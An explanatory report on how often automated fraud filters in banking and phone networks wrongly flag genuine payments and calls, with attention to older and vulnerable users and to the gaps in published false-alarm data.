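# False positives in AI fraud protection for older and vulnerable users

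## How fraud filters decide, and what counts as a false positive

Banks, phone companies and makers of phone software use automatic filters to protect people from fraud. A filter checks each payment, call or message for signs of a scam and then lets it through, attaches a warning, delays it or stops it. Filters miss some scams, and they also treat some genuine payments, calls and messages as scams. The second kind of mistake is called a false positive, or false alarm. Both kinds can harm older people. Criminals take large sums from them, and a stopped payment or silenced call can keep them from reaching their family or doctor or from using their own money.

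A 78-year-old woman uses her banking app to send £3,000 to her grandson, who has just opened an account she has never paid into. If he really asked her for the money, say for the deposit on a flat, the payment is genuine and a bank that stops it has raised a false alarm. If a criminal imitated him on the phone, the payment is a scam. In both cases, the bank's records may show the usual customer on her usual phone sending a large sum by her standards to a recipient with no history.

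Criminals do imitate relatives in this way. The US Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes how Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, mistook an AI voice clone for her daughter, crying after a car accident. She gave a courier over $15,000 in cash before she spoke to her real daughter. But victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, while Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3.5 billion to investment scams, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

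A bank that suspects that the grandmother's payment is fraudulent can warn her and let her carry on. It can also place a hold, which delays the payment for a set time before the bank releases or cancels it, or impose a block, which stops the payment or her whole account until someone releases it. If she has named a trusted contact for the bank to consult when it is worried about her, it can call that person as well.

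### Three kinds of filter

Bank monitoring checks a payment before the money leaves. The simplest version is a fixed rule written by staff, such as "hold any first payment above £2,000 to a new recipient". Confirmation of payee, the British check that compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, also follows a fixed procedure. A payment to a customer's grandson passes this check because the account is in his name.

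Other bank systems use machine learning. Engineers train a model on past payments labelled as scam or genuine, and the model gives each new payment a risk score based on details that may include the amount, the age of the receiving account, and how the customer types and moves through the app. The system acts when the score is above a set threshold. BioCatch, which sells software that analyses customer behaviour, argues in a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, that behaviour can reveal a problem even when the login details are valid. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's claim, and the foreword includes no false-alarm figures.

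Phone systems assess callers before anyone answers. Call labelling shows a warning such as "Scam Likely" on the screen when the phone rings. Call screening uses software to answer or question the caller before the phone's owner does. Some decisions follow fixed rules, such as blocking a number that no network has issued or letting through anyone in the owner's contacts. Others use statistical or learned scores based on patterns such as how many calls a number makes in an hour, how short they are and how often people complain. These scores rate the number without considering what the caller wants to say, so a hospital switchboard that makes hundreds of short calls can resemble a fraudulent call centre. A grandson calling from a new number is treated as an unknown caller.

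Other tools read messages or listen to conversations. They include spam filters in messaging apps, assistants that a user can ask about a suspicious text, and phone software that follows a live call and sounds a warning. Older tools match links and phrases against a list, while newer ones use language models to assess the wording as a whole. This change matters more now because, as the Senate Aging Committee notes, AI has removed the clumsy grammar that used to give fraudulent emails away. The remaining signs include urgency, a request for secrecy and an unusual way of paying. A genuine message from a grandson who is about to lose his flat and does not want his mother to know may show the first two.

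Companies sell all of these as "AI protection", and many products combine the two methods by applying a fixed rule to a learned score. When judging such a product, it helps to know which part raises the alert. Staff can read a rule, explain it to a customer and count in advance how many people it will flag, but it treats every first payment of £3,000 alike. A learned score can take many signs into account, but it is only as good as the past cases used to train it, and bank staff may struggle to tell the grandmother why her payment scored high.

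### When the real customer makes the payment

Unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, is easier to detect because a third party makes the payment. The bank can look for signs of an intruder, such as an unfamiliar device or a purchase in a country the customer has never visited. It can also ask the customer "was this you?" and rely on the answer. According to UK Finance, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025.

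In an authorised payment scam, which British sources call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the victim into making the payment personally. The password, device and fingerprint are all correct because the right person is using them, and the customer truthfully answers yes when asked "was this you?" The customer is mistaken about the payment, but the bank cannot directly see that. UK Finance's members recorded 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% in a year. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 5% over the same period.

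How hard a scam is to detect depends on what the victim believes. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, she means to pay one person but pays a criminal instead, as when a scammer poses as her grandson. A name check may expose him, unless he has an explanation for why the money must go to a friend's account. In malicious payee fraud, she pays the person or firm she intended to pay, but the investment, goods or romance is fake. The names match, and a customer who trusts the recipient is likely to click past a warning. These scams also tend to start with small payments that look ordinary, and the average romance scam in the 2025 figures involved 9.7 payments. Malicious payee fraud made up about three-quarters of all authorised losses that year, £437 million.

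Useful evidence of fraud sometimes lies outside the payment. In April 2025 a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Officers arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud. A scoring model would have been assessing a large payment to a builder, which many people make.

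### Why most alerts are false

Scams are a small share of all payments. This share, called the base rate, strongly affects how many of a filter's alerts are correct. For illustration, suppose that 100 payments in every million are scams, and that a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of genuine payments. For every million payments, it would flag 80 scams and about 5,000 genuine payments, so about 1.6% of its alerts would be scams.

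The false-positive rate is the share of all genuine items that the system wrongly flags, here 0.5%. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged items that really are scams, here 1.6%. More than 98 alerts in 100 are wrong in this example, though a manager who hears "a false-positive rate of half a per cent" may picture one in 200. If the bank stops the grandmother's £3,000, the alert alone is therefore weak evidence against her grandson. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this filter gives the right answer for 99.5% of payments, while a system that approved every payment would be right for 99.99%.

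Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more scams through. If the filter still caught 80 scams per million payments, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500 genuine payments for half of the alerts to be right. Whether a bank should accept more missed scams to get closer to that rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Based on published figures, the real base rate in Britain is close to the invented one. UK Finance's members counted 486,050 scam payments in 2025 over Faster Payments, the network that carries most everyday bank transfers in the UK. The network handled 5,548 million payments that year, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026), so about 88 in every million were scams. The total includes standing orders and payments scheduled in advance, which are less typical of scams. If every scam payment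 was a single immediate transfer, the rate among such transfers was about 103 per million. Both rates are probably too low, since some victims never report.

The rate also differs by bank. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees British payment networks, found between 30 and 131 scam payments per million sent by customers of the 14 largest banking groups from January to 7 October 2024 (*2024 APP scam performance data*, 2026). In the same data, the rate varies far more by the firm that received the money. The table applies the same imaginary filter, with its 80% and 0.5% rates, to several of these figures.

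| Payments | Scams per million | Scams caught | Genuine payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by AIB customers, 2024 | 30 | 24 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| All Faster Payments, 2025 | 88 | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| Illustration | 100 | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Sent by Starling customers, 2024 | 131 | 105 | 5,000 | 2.1% |
| Received by Prepay Technologies, 2024 | 2,496 | 1,997 | 4,990 | 29% |

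The last row helps explain why banks care so much about where a payment is going. With the same error rates, a far larger share of the filter's alerts are correct when it checks only payments to a destination that attracts scams. This disadvantages honest people who bank there. If the grandson opened his new account with such a firm, his grandmother's payment starts out more suspect, though neither has done anything wrong.

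At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a year of Faster Payments would produce nearly 28 million false alarms, though a real filter may do much better and bank staff can review alerts before acting on them. Any filter that sometimes stops genuine payments creates some friction, so UK Finance cannot be literally right that the industry has put more hurdles in front of fraudsters "without creating friction for consumers". How much friction there is, and for whom, has to be measured.

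False positives are hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which payments were scams. People often take months or years to recognise an investment or romance fraud, so a payment that counts as genuine today may count as a scam later. Some cases stay in dispute. Consumers made about 438,300 claims under Britain's reimbursement rules between October 2024 and March 2026, of which about 301,500 fell within the rules, according to the PSR (2026). A quarrel with a trader over bad work, for example, is a civil dispute and does not qualify. Banks have also disagreed over payments that customers send to their own accounts elsewhere and then lose from there. When a bank cancels a payment, nobody may ever learn whether it was genuine, a problem known as missing outcomes.

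### Older and vulnerable customers

Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 and reported losses of $7.7 billion, 59% more than in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports and recorded losses of about $3 billion for the same age group and year. The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the FTC's figure, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Because so many people never report fraud, the FTC estimates that the true total is between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

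In reports from 2023, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, although they often lost much more when they did. A vulnerable customer is someone whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement or low confidence with technology, make harm more likely. Age alone does not make someone vulnerable. The 78-year-old may be a retired accountant who checks her balance every morning. But if her husband died last month, or she finds the banking app bewildering, she is vulnerable, and so is a 35-year-old man in the same position. Vulnerable customers can be harmed by false alarms as well as by fraud, because a wrong block does more harm to someone who cannot manage an appeal.

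Banks often don't know which customers are vulnerable. British police forces can tell payment firms about a customer whose circumstances make fraud more likely, but UK Finance counted only 741 such notices in 2025, compared with more than 240,000 cases of authorised fraud on personal accounts. For almost all other customers, banks have to rely on what the customer discloses or staff notice. Banks have every customer's date of birth on file, which makes it tempting to use age as a substitute for vulnerability, but age is a poor indicator of it.

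## Counting false alarms in bank payment checks

To learn how often its filter is wrong, a bank has to find out later whether each flagged payment was a scam. It usually can if the payment went through. British banks must refund many fraud victims, so those who discover a fraud have good reason to report it, and a payment that nobody complains about was probably genuine. If the payment was never made, there is no victim to report it, and nobody learns what the recipient would have done with the money. These missing outcomes distort most of the figures that banks publish about the scams they prevent.

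Suppose the 78-year-old's bank warns her about criminals who pose as relatives, and she cancels the £3,000 payment. The warning protected her savings if the caller was a criminal, but if it was her grandson, he may have to borrow the deposit from a friend or lose the flat. The bank's records show one alert and one cancelled payment in either case, so somebody at the bank has to decide how to count it. Adding the £3,000 to the total kept from scammers makes the bank look better, but a bank that always does this will never find a false alarm among its cancelled payments, because it counts them all as scams.

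### Payments that customers abandon

National Australia Bank (NAB), one of Australia's four largest banks, shows customers an alert in its app or on its website when a payment looks out of character or raises scam concerns. NAB (2025) reported that customers received almost one million alerts and abandoned more than A$195 million of payments after seeing them between October 2024 and March 2025. The bank also stopped or recovered more than A$48 million that was on its way to scammers, which it counts separately.

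NAB defines an abandoned payment as one that the customer decides against after making enquiries or checking the details, whether or not a scam was involved. The definition covers customers who cancel because they spot a wrong digit in an account number or find a cheaper plumber. NAB's system runs the check when a customer enters a new payee, and the prompts help people avoid their own errors as well as scams, according to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*.

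Most customers who see an alert still make the payment. NAB (2023) announced that it had intervened in more than A$270 million of payments over 15 weeks, and that customers abandoned 12% of payments after a prompt, worth about A$290,000 a day. Over the 15 weeks, that comes to roughly A$30 million, or 11% of the A$270 million. Customers sent the other A$240 million after seeing the alert, and some of it surely went to criminals. NAB's statements don't include the number of these customers who later reported a scam, although a bank could count such reports without much difficulty.

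Claims about the abandoned payments have become more confident than the evidence supports. About eight months after launching the alerts, NAB announced A$50 million of abandoned payments under a headline about "potential scam payments saved", but acknowledged in the text that many customers complete their payments. The trade journalist Mina Martin wrote of "prevented scam transactions" in *NAB alerts prevent $50m in potential scam payments*. BioCatch, whose software NAB uses, cites the A$195 million as proof that friction works.

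If a bank sent warnings at random to 100,000 customers, each making a genuine payment of A$1,000, and 12% gave up, it would record A$12 million of abandoned payments, none of them involving a scam. NAB's real alerts are not random, and some of the A$195 million in abandoned payments must have been heading for criminals. But the total would also rise if NAB's filter flagged more genuine payments, so it does not measure how well the filter works.

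Customers of Australia's four largest banks made A$845 million of scam payments in the year to June 2022, according to *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023), a review by ASIC, the country's financial conduct regulator. NAB's abandoned payments alone total about A$390 million a year, nearly half that amount. The comparison is loose because the years differ and ASIC's total leaves out scams that a bank prevented before the customer made the payment. Even so, it would be surprising if nearly all the abandoned money had been heading for scammers.

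Another way to handle missing outcomes is to ignore them, as that exclusion does. ASIC calculated that the four banks detected and stopped about 13% of scam payments by value, with a range of 5% to 18% across the banks. This figure is more reliable than a total of abandoned payments because it covers only payments that the banks had classed as scams. But it doesn't count warnings that made customers reconsider, and it doesn't cover genuine payments.

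One of the four banks told ASIC that its scam team for customers over 70 had declined or prevented A$32.6 million of scam transactions between November 2020 and February 2022. Staff who talk to a customer at length can often establish that a payment is a scam, so this total may be more reliable than NAB's. There is no matching figure for genuine payments that the team declined or talked customers out of, so the number of older people it wrongly hindered is unknown.

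### Santander's question about Facebook Marketplace

Santander's British bank came closer to measuring its false alarms, apparently without intending to. In December 2023 it began questioning customers who were sending money for goods on Facebook Marketplace. It asked, among other things, whether they had seen the item in person. If a customer said no, Santander stopped the transfer and advised the customer to see the item or pay by card. But customers could go back and change their answer. Thousands did, and the bank could then see what happened to payments it had first stopped.

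Santander's *Over 1,800 customers saved from potential Facebook Marketplace scams* reports results from 5 December 2023 to 13 May 2024. Of 45,427 customers who tried to pay, 35,588 said they had seen the item, and their payments went through. Another 1,899 said they had not seen it and never paid. The remaining 7,950 were blocked, then changed their answer and paid. Of these, 240 (about 3%) later reported a purchase scam.

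Santander therefore stopped 9,849 payments at first. In 7,710 of these cases (78%), the customers changed their answers and reported no scam. Nobody knows how many of the 1,899 abandoned payments were genuine, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 78%, if all of them were scams, to 98%, if none were.

The table shows the effect of different assumptions about the 1,899. The false-positive rate also depends on how many genuine payments Santander let through immediately. Santander recorded 439 scam victims in total, so 199 of them were outside the group that changed their answers. Subtracting those 199 leaves 35,389 genuine payments that went through immediately.

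| Share of the 1,899 that were scams | Scams prevented | False alarms among initial stops | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9,609 (98%) | 2% | 21% |
| 3%, as among those who changed their answer | 57 | 9,552 (97%) | 3% | 21% |
| Half | 950 | 8,659 (88%) | 12% | 20% |
| All | 1,899 | 7,710 (78%) | 22% | 18% |

Under any of these assumptions, the question initially stopped about one genuine purchase in five. The benefit is much less certain. Santander may have prevented 1,899 scams or none, and the data can't narrow that down. The customers who gave up probably included a higher share of scam targets than those who persisted, since a buyer is likely to drop out when a seller refuses to show the goods. That makes 3% a sensible low estimate, but there is no similar basis for a high one.

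Santander's head of fraud risk management, Chris Ainsley, said that hundreds of customers had changed their answers because of pressure from criminals. That may well be true of most who went on to report a scam, but it does not explain why the other 7,710 changed theirs. Many presumably wanted the item and gave a false answer to get the payment through, and some may have misread the question. Others may have taken the advice, gone to see the item and then truthfully answered yes. The check worked as Santander intended for those buyers, although it delayed genuine purchases.

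Unreported scams would lower the share of false alarms, but not by much. If only one victim in three told the bank, the 7,950 would include 720 scams, and the lower end of the range would fall from 78% to 73%. People who paid in early May 2024 also had little time to notice that nothing had arrived. Santander's release gives the number who never paid as 1,899 in one place and 1,889 in another, and only 1,889 makes the three groups add up to 45,427. It also gives the number of victims who had changed their answers as both 240 and 263. The alternative figures move the ends of the range by less than one percentage point.

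These rates are not a reliable guide to other bank checks. Santander used a questionnaire with a fixed rule, and a learned risk score may do better or worse. The figures cover customers of all ages, with no separate results for older people. Marketplace transfers are also much riskier than ordinary payments. About 1% of the 43,538 that went through led to a reported scam, more than 100 times the rate across Faster Payments. A similarly blunt question asked of everyone making a bank transfer would catch far fewer scams for each person it stopped.

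Any bank that lets customers continue after a warning could make the same calculation by counting how many of them report a scam in the following months. For abandoned payments, staff can phone a sample of customers and ask what happened. They can also check whether another victim reports the same receiving account, or whether the customer pays the same person a week later without trouble. Some cases will stay unknown, and a bank that records them that way instead of counting them as scams can report a range like the one for Santander.

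### Alerts for each scam caught

Few organisations publish the number of alerts they raise for each scam they catch. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, announced one such ratio in 2024, in *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud*. Pay.UK gave past Faster Payments data to Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace, and each company built machine-learning models to detect fraud. Over three months the models raised fraud detection by 40% on average, with what Pay.UK calls a "5:1 false positive rate". That ratio usually means that the models flagged five genuine payments for every fraudulent one, so about one alert in six would have been correct. This is a measure of precision rather than a false-positive rate.

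Using past payments avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes. The money had already moved, so victims had time to report fraud and a model's alert could not change what happened. This makes the result better evidence than a total of abandoned payments. It still doesn't show how the models would perform in live use, because criminals had no chance to adapt to them and no customers had to respond to alerts.

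Featurespace says that, at a ratio of five to one, it found 43% by value of the fraud that had got past banks' existing controls. The ratio covers only the additional alerts, so it does not show how accurate the banks' own alerts were. Pay.UK estimates that the service would detect £112 million of fraud in a year, while Featurespace says that using its results across the whole network would save an additional £279 million. Both are promoting a product, so these sums are best treated as claims.

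A target of five false alarms for each scam caught is demanding when scams are so rare. With about 88 scams per million payments, a filter that caught 40% of them would catch 35. To meet the target, it could flag only 176 genuine payments per million, or about one in 5,700, which is far below the 0.5% false-positive rate in the earlier illustration. Even one in 5,700 would mean nearly a million false alarms a year across Faster Payments. BioCatch advertises a "best-in-class alert rate", meaning the share of all transactions that make a bank intervene, but it gives no figure for comparison.

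Singapore's police publish counts of alerts and scams for their joint operations with banks. Software passes information between the police Anti-Scam Centre and the banks, and staff then text customers who may be victims. In the operation at the end of 2025, the texts went to people who had already sent money to accounts linked to scams, according to Stomp's *Over $34.2 million in losses prevented after 3,500 scam attempts thwarted*. The texts were therefore not checks on payments in progress, and the recipients were much more likely than average to be victims.

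The table uses figures from Stomp for the late 2025 operation, the Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Five Partnering Banks* (2026) for March and April 2026, the force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) for May and June, and AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) for the autumn. The police give most of these figures as "over" a round number, so the ratios are approximate.

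| Operation | Texts sent | Customers alerted | Scams disrupted | Losses averted | Texts per scam disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | 3,900 | 3,500 | 3,500 | S$34.2m | 1 |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 5,600 | Not given | 500 | S$37m | 11 |
| May–Jun 2026 | 3,800 | 3,300 | 600 | S$38m | 6 |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | 27,000 | 15,000 | 900 | S$35m | 30 |

In late 2025 the number of scams disrupted equaled the number of customers alerted, so the police appear to have counted every alerted customer as a scam stopped. By autumn 2026 they were counting one disrupted scam for about every 17 customers. The counting method seems to have changed, and anyone who took the earlier figures at face value would have thought the alerts were never wrong.

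The newer ratios are not false-alarm rates either. About 14,000 customers received a text in September or October 2026 but do not appear among the disrupted scams. Some may have made genuine payments, while others may have been victims who ignored the text or had lost all their money before it arrived. The police do not separate these groups. But the operation sent about seven times as many texts as the one in May and June and averted slightly less in losses, so the additional texts do not seem to have saved much additional money.

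### What British banks have not disclosed

An independent evaluation in Britain could have filled some of these gaps. The PSR commissioned a consultancy, Frontier Economics, to assess its refund rule and its publication of banks' scam figures. From September 2025 to June 2026, Frontier collected data from payment firms, surveyed them, interviewed them and other interested parties, and used existing regulatory and industry data. It concluded in its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) that fraud controls had added friction for some consumers and businesses. Firms described more warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had frozen more payments than ever before.

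Frontier could not establish how much friction there was because firms did not provide comparable data on how often they held payments, their false-positive rates or the number of genuine payments they delayed. Most of the evidence is therefore what firms and others told the evaluators. Frontier reports that the friction falls mainly on riskier payments and customers. One firm said it concentrated on older people with large balances and on people less confident with technology, so older and vulnerable customers may be getting a disproportionate share of false alarms.

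Many banks probably have at least some of the missing figures. ASIC's review of the four Australian banks found that, when setting a detection rule, they generally considered its false-positive rate, its effect on customers and the size of the possible loss. In the British survey, one firm said it had held more payments when the refund rule came in but was now flagging fewer genuine ones, which it could hardly know without counting them. Comparable figures are harder to publish because one bank may count alerts while another counts customers, and each has its own way of deciding that a payment was genuine.

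ASIC found that some banks could not review every scam alert promptly, or at all. In one case, a bank's system held three payments for eight hours so that staff could assess them, then released the money when nobody had acted in time. Recording such a payment as "released" is not evidence that it was genuine, because nobody checked it.

The lack of figures also affects the evaluation's main financial result. Frontier Economics estimated that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by £73 million a year after the refund rule began, while firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier thinks this is conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy. But the calculation leaves out the cost to customers whose genuine payments the new controls delayed. Nobody knows how many extra false alarms the controls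 caused, but if there were a million a year, about as many as a filter working at five to one might produce, an average cost of £17 to £29 each would cancel the benefit.

The evaluation contains one measurement of friction. Open Banking allows other firms to start payments from a customer's bank account, for instance at an online shop's checkout. One such firm, which wants fewer checks, told Frontier that the completion rate for these payments fell by about ten percentage points after a bank began asking customers paying a merchant for the first time to use a card reader. Most people paying a shop are making a genuine purchase, so most of the lost payments were probably genuine. The figure covers only one bank, but any bank could make the same before-and-after comparison on its own payments.

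Frontier also noted that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, had reported relatively few complaints about delays. That is some evidence that severe, unresolved delays are uncommon, but weak evidence about the number of false alarms, because several things have to happen before a false alarm becomes an ombudsman complaint. The customer first has to realise that the alarm was false. The grandmother who cancelled her payment may believe she avoided a scam until her grandson rings to ask where the money is. If she does realise, the payment may go through the next day, which leaves her little to complain about. She would normally have to complain to the bank before going to the ombudsman. And if her grandson lost the flat because of the delay, he is not the customer whose payment the bank stopped.

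Few customers complain to the ombudsman even when they have lost money. At most firms in Frontier's own data, only one or two of every 100 refund claims led to an ombudsman complaint, though some claimants had no reason to complain because their bank had refunded them in full. Still, people who have waited a day for a genuine payment have less at stake than people who have lost their savings, so they are likely to complain less often. If one false alarm in 10,000 led to an ombudsman complaint, a million false alarms would produce 100 complaints.

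The worst false alarms could be among the least likely to appear in the complaint figures. A consumer organisation told Frontier about a scam victim who could barely move around and relied heavily on online banking, as an example of the harm that freezes and delays can do. Someone in her position who loses access to her account may also lose her easiest way of contacting the bank.

Some customers welcome being stopped. A British bank told Frontier that people who first complained about the questions came to see that the bank was looking after them. That is relevant to how much harm a false alarm does, but the payment was still genuine, so the bank should still count it as a false alarm. These reports of goodwill also came from firms and consumer groups, which may hear less from customers who moved their money elsewhere.

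Complaints can also appear outside official channels. In late 2025, Singapore's *Straits Times* newspaper published one letter objecting that banks were holding up genuine transfers and another asking banks to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts. *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (2025) acknowledged the concerns about delays and defended the checks as a response to scams that had cost many victims large amounts of savings. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and financial regulator.

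MAS went further the following February, after a member of parliament, Gabriel Lam, asked whether banks would face tougher standards for spotting fraud as it happened. In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, answered that a "substantial number of flagged transactions are ultimately legitimate". He said that victims had made the transfers themselves in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, and that even sophisticated systems struggle to tell these from ordinary payments. He also acknowledged that Singapore's rule requiring banks to block or hold certain large transfers for at least 24 hours had inconvenienced genuine customers. Regulators seldom say so plainly that many alerts are false, but MAS gave no figure, and a "substantial number" could mean a third of all alerts or the 98% at the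 top of Santander's range.

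## Counting false alarms in call blocking and call screening

Missing outcomes are an even bigger problem for calls than for payments. A bank that stops a payment knows where the money was going and can ring the customer to ask about it. A phone company that stops a call may know little more than the number and the time, and the person it is protecting may never learn that anyone rang. The caller may reach voicemail and assume nobody was in.

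Unwanted calls are much more common than scam payments. Trading standards officers in Scotland found that about 40% of calls to older and vulnerable residents were nuisance calls, according to Action Fraud's *Nuisance calls make up 40 per cent of calls to elderly and vulnerable*. The imaginary filter from the payments example catches 80% of bad items and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine ones. If it checked 1,000 of those calls, it would stop 320 nuisance calls and three genuine ones, so 99% of its alerts would be right, compared with 1.6% for payments.

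A filter with high precision can still block important calls. If the 78-year-old receives 40 genuine calls a month, this filter would stop one of them every five months. Calls from unfamiliar numbers are most at risk, such as one from a hospital or from a phone her grandson borrowed after losing his own. Her daughter's weekly call from a saved number is unlikely to be blocked.

Nuisance calls include lawful sales calls as well as scams. Strictly speaking, blocking a real double-glazing firm is a false alarm, although few people would complain. Much of the disagreement over error rates is about whether to count such calls as false alarms.

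### Blocking and labelling in the network

The simplest network filters use a list of numbers that should never make calls. *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), an order from the US phone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires every company that carries a call to use one. The list may include invalid numbers, unused numbers, and numbers whose owners have asked for them to be blocked. Honest callers have no reason to use any of these, so mistakes should be rare. However, if a number comes into use before a company updates its list, the filter could block a new clinic's calls for a while. The FCC lets companies leave unused numbers off their lists, partly because some cannot update them in real time.

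Other filters look for suspicious calling patterns, and these cause more trouble for honest callers. A June 2020 FCC report, quoted at length in Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, includes the example of a US credit union that calculated that two phone companies had blocked more than 100,000 of its calls in three months of 2019. Its trade association explained that many short calls from one freephone number can look like a scam in which criminals ring briefly to make people call back. A credit union warning its members about fraud can produce the same pattern, as can a hospital switchboard.

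Phone companies can reduce false alarms by checking numbers before they block them. AT&T told the FCC that its investigators look into each number first, which includes calling it.

Complaint data introduces a different kind of error, because people report callers who annoy them as well as callers who try to defraud them. Google acknowledges in *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?* (2025) that this leads to spam labels on legitimate businesses. Its example is a car dealership following up with a possible buyer, a call that some people welcome and others consider a nuisance. Scammers can often escape these labels by changing numbers before enough people have complained.

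Caller-ID authentication is meant to show whether a call really comes from the number on the screen. Under the North American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signed statement of how far it can vouch for the call, and the receiving company checks the signature. Google's phone app may show a tick beside a verified call, and its spam-detection models also use the result. A genuine call can lack a signature because it began on an older network or came from abroad, since only the US and Canada have adopted the system. A missing signature may not be enough to get the call blocked, but it leaves less evidence that the call is genuine. A scammer's call can still receive the highest rating if the scammer's phone company vouches for it.

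Labels leave people to decide whether to answer, but on Google's Pixel phones, people answered calls from unknown numbers 34% less often when the screen showed a spam label. Google does not report genuine calls separately, so the figure includes missed calls from hospitals as well as avoided scams.

People who use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, can find it harder to second-guess a label. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, report that screen readers may announce "Scam Likely" without reading out the caller's details. A blind person then can't recognise the surgery's number and answer anyway. The evidence is a small number of interviews, and one participant's phone read out both the number and the label, so the problem probably depends on the phone. Any company that labels calls could test for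 it in an afternoon.

### Why phone companies and callers report such different error rates

In 2019 the FCC asked how false positives were defined for call-blocking tools and how often false positives occurred. The rates in its 2020 report, as quoted by Commsrisk, differ by a factor of 100 or more.

| Who reported it | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, phone company | Far below 1% | Its "false-positive rate", with no further detail |
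| TNS, call-analysis company | 0.2% | Calls it rated that turned out to be false positives, based on customer feedback |
| Nomorobo, call-blocking company | 0.03% to 0.21% | Monthly rates for landline calls, 2019 to January 2020 |
| ACA International, debt collectors' trade body | 21% | Lawful calls that phone companies blocked |
| Encore, debt buyer | 45% | Calling numbers that received a "severe" or "high risk" label |

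The low figures come from companies that sell or provide blocking. TNS based its rate on customer feedback, which can include only the mistakes that customers noticed and reported, so its 0.2% is best read as a minimum.

It is also unclear whether some of these percentages are shares of all analysed calls or only of blocked calls. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools*, from a company that sells call-analysis software, describes the estimates as shares of all analysed calls. A legal commentary on JD Supra treats them as shares of blocked calls, and argues that even 0.2% means millions of wanted calls lost. The difference can be large. Suppose a company analyses a million calls, of which 400,000 are unwanted, and blocks 100,000, including 2,000 genuine ones. The wrongly blocked calls are 0.2% of all calls, 0.3% of genuine calls and 2% of blocked calls.

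The highest figures come from callers with an interest in getting through. A study by Number Sentry followed more than 220,000 calls from 561 numbers over three weeks, according to ACA International, the debt collectors' trade group. Phone companies blocked over 21% of the calls and labelled over 25% of the rest, and over 24% of the labels were wrong. Of every 100 lawful calls, about 21 never arrived and about five more arrived with a wrong label. This method is better than counting complaints because the researchers knew who was calling and didn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. But debt collectors attract more complaints than most callers, and the FCC noted that some of the blocking may have matched settings that customers had chosen.

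According to TransNexus' *Robocall blocking report reply comments*, phone companies also told the FCC that some callers cause their own calls to be blocked by using invalid numbers, or one number for several purposes. An honest organisation can make either mistake, and a patient waiting for its call can't control how it sets up its phones.

Both sets of figures could be roughly right. If callers like the debt collectors made 1% of all genuine calls and lost 21% of them, while nobody else lost any, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.21%. A hospital could learn very little about its own calls from that average. To be useful, error rates need to be reported separately for each type of caller, such as health services, banks and private individuals.

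In a 2023 Google survey of 551 American adults, 31% said they had missed at least one important call in the previous three months because it was wrongly labelled as spam. This can happen even when the error rate is low. Someone who gets one spam-labelled call a day receives about 90 in three months, and one wrong label among them is an error rate of about 1%. The survey relies on people's memory and leaves out missed calls they never found out about. Google also sells phones partly on their call protection, and its paper promotes Pixel features.

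The published company figures are several years old. The FCC's second report, in June 2021, again described companies as reporting few false positives, according to Hutch Post (2021). Researchers could get better figures from lists of blocked calls, which the FCC requires phone companies to give customers on request, at least for blocking that customers can turn on or off. With permission, they could collect these lists from a few hundred older people, identify the callers and count the genuine ones. Also counting the calls that got through would give a false-positive rate that didn't depend on complaints.

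### Silencing and screening on the phone

Some phone settings act on every unfamiliar caller, however the network has labelled the call. An iPhone can silence calls from numbers its owner has not saved or recently dialled and send them to voicemail. This setting doesn't try to detect scams, so it silences every genuine caller whose number the phone doesn't recognise. Google gives doctors' offices and delivery drivers as examples of callers people miss this way.

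Google found that 60% of Americans typically reject or ignore calls from unknown numbers, so silencing those calls would change little for them on an ordinary day. It matters more when the grandmother is expecting a call from a new consultant and would have picked up. Voicemail helps only if the caller leaves a message and she listens to it, and one of Sharevski's participants never checked theirs.

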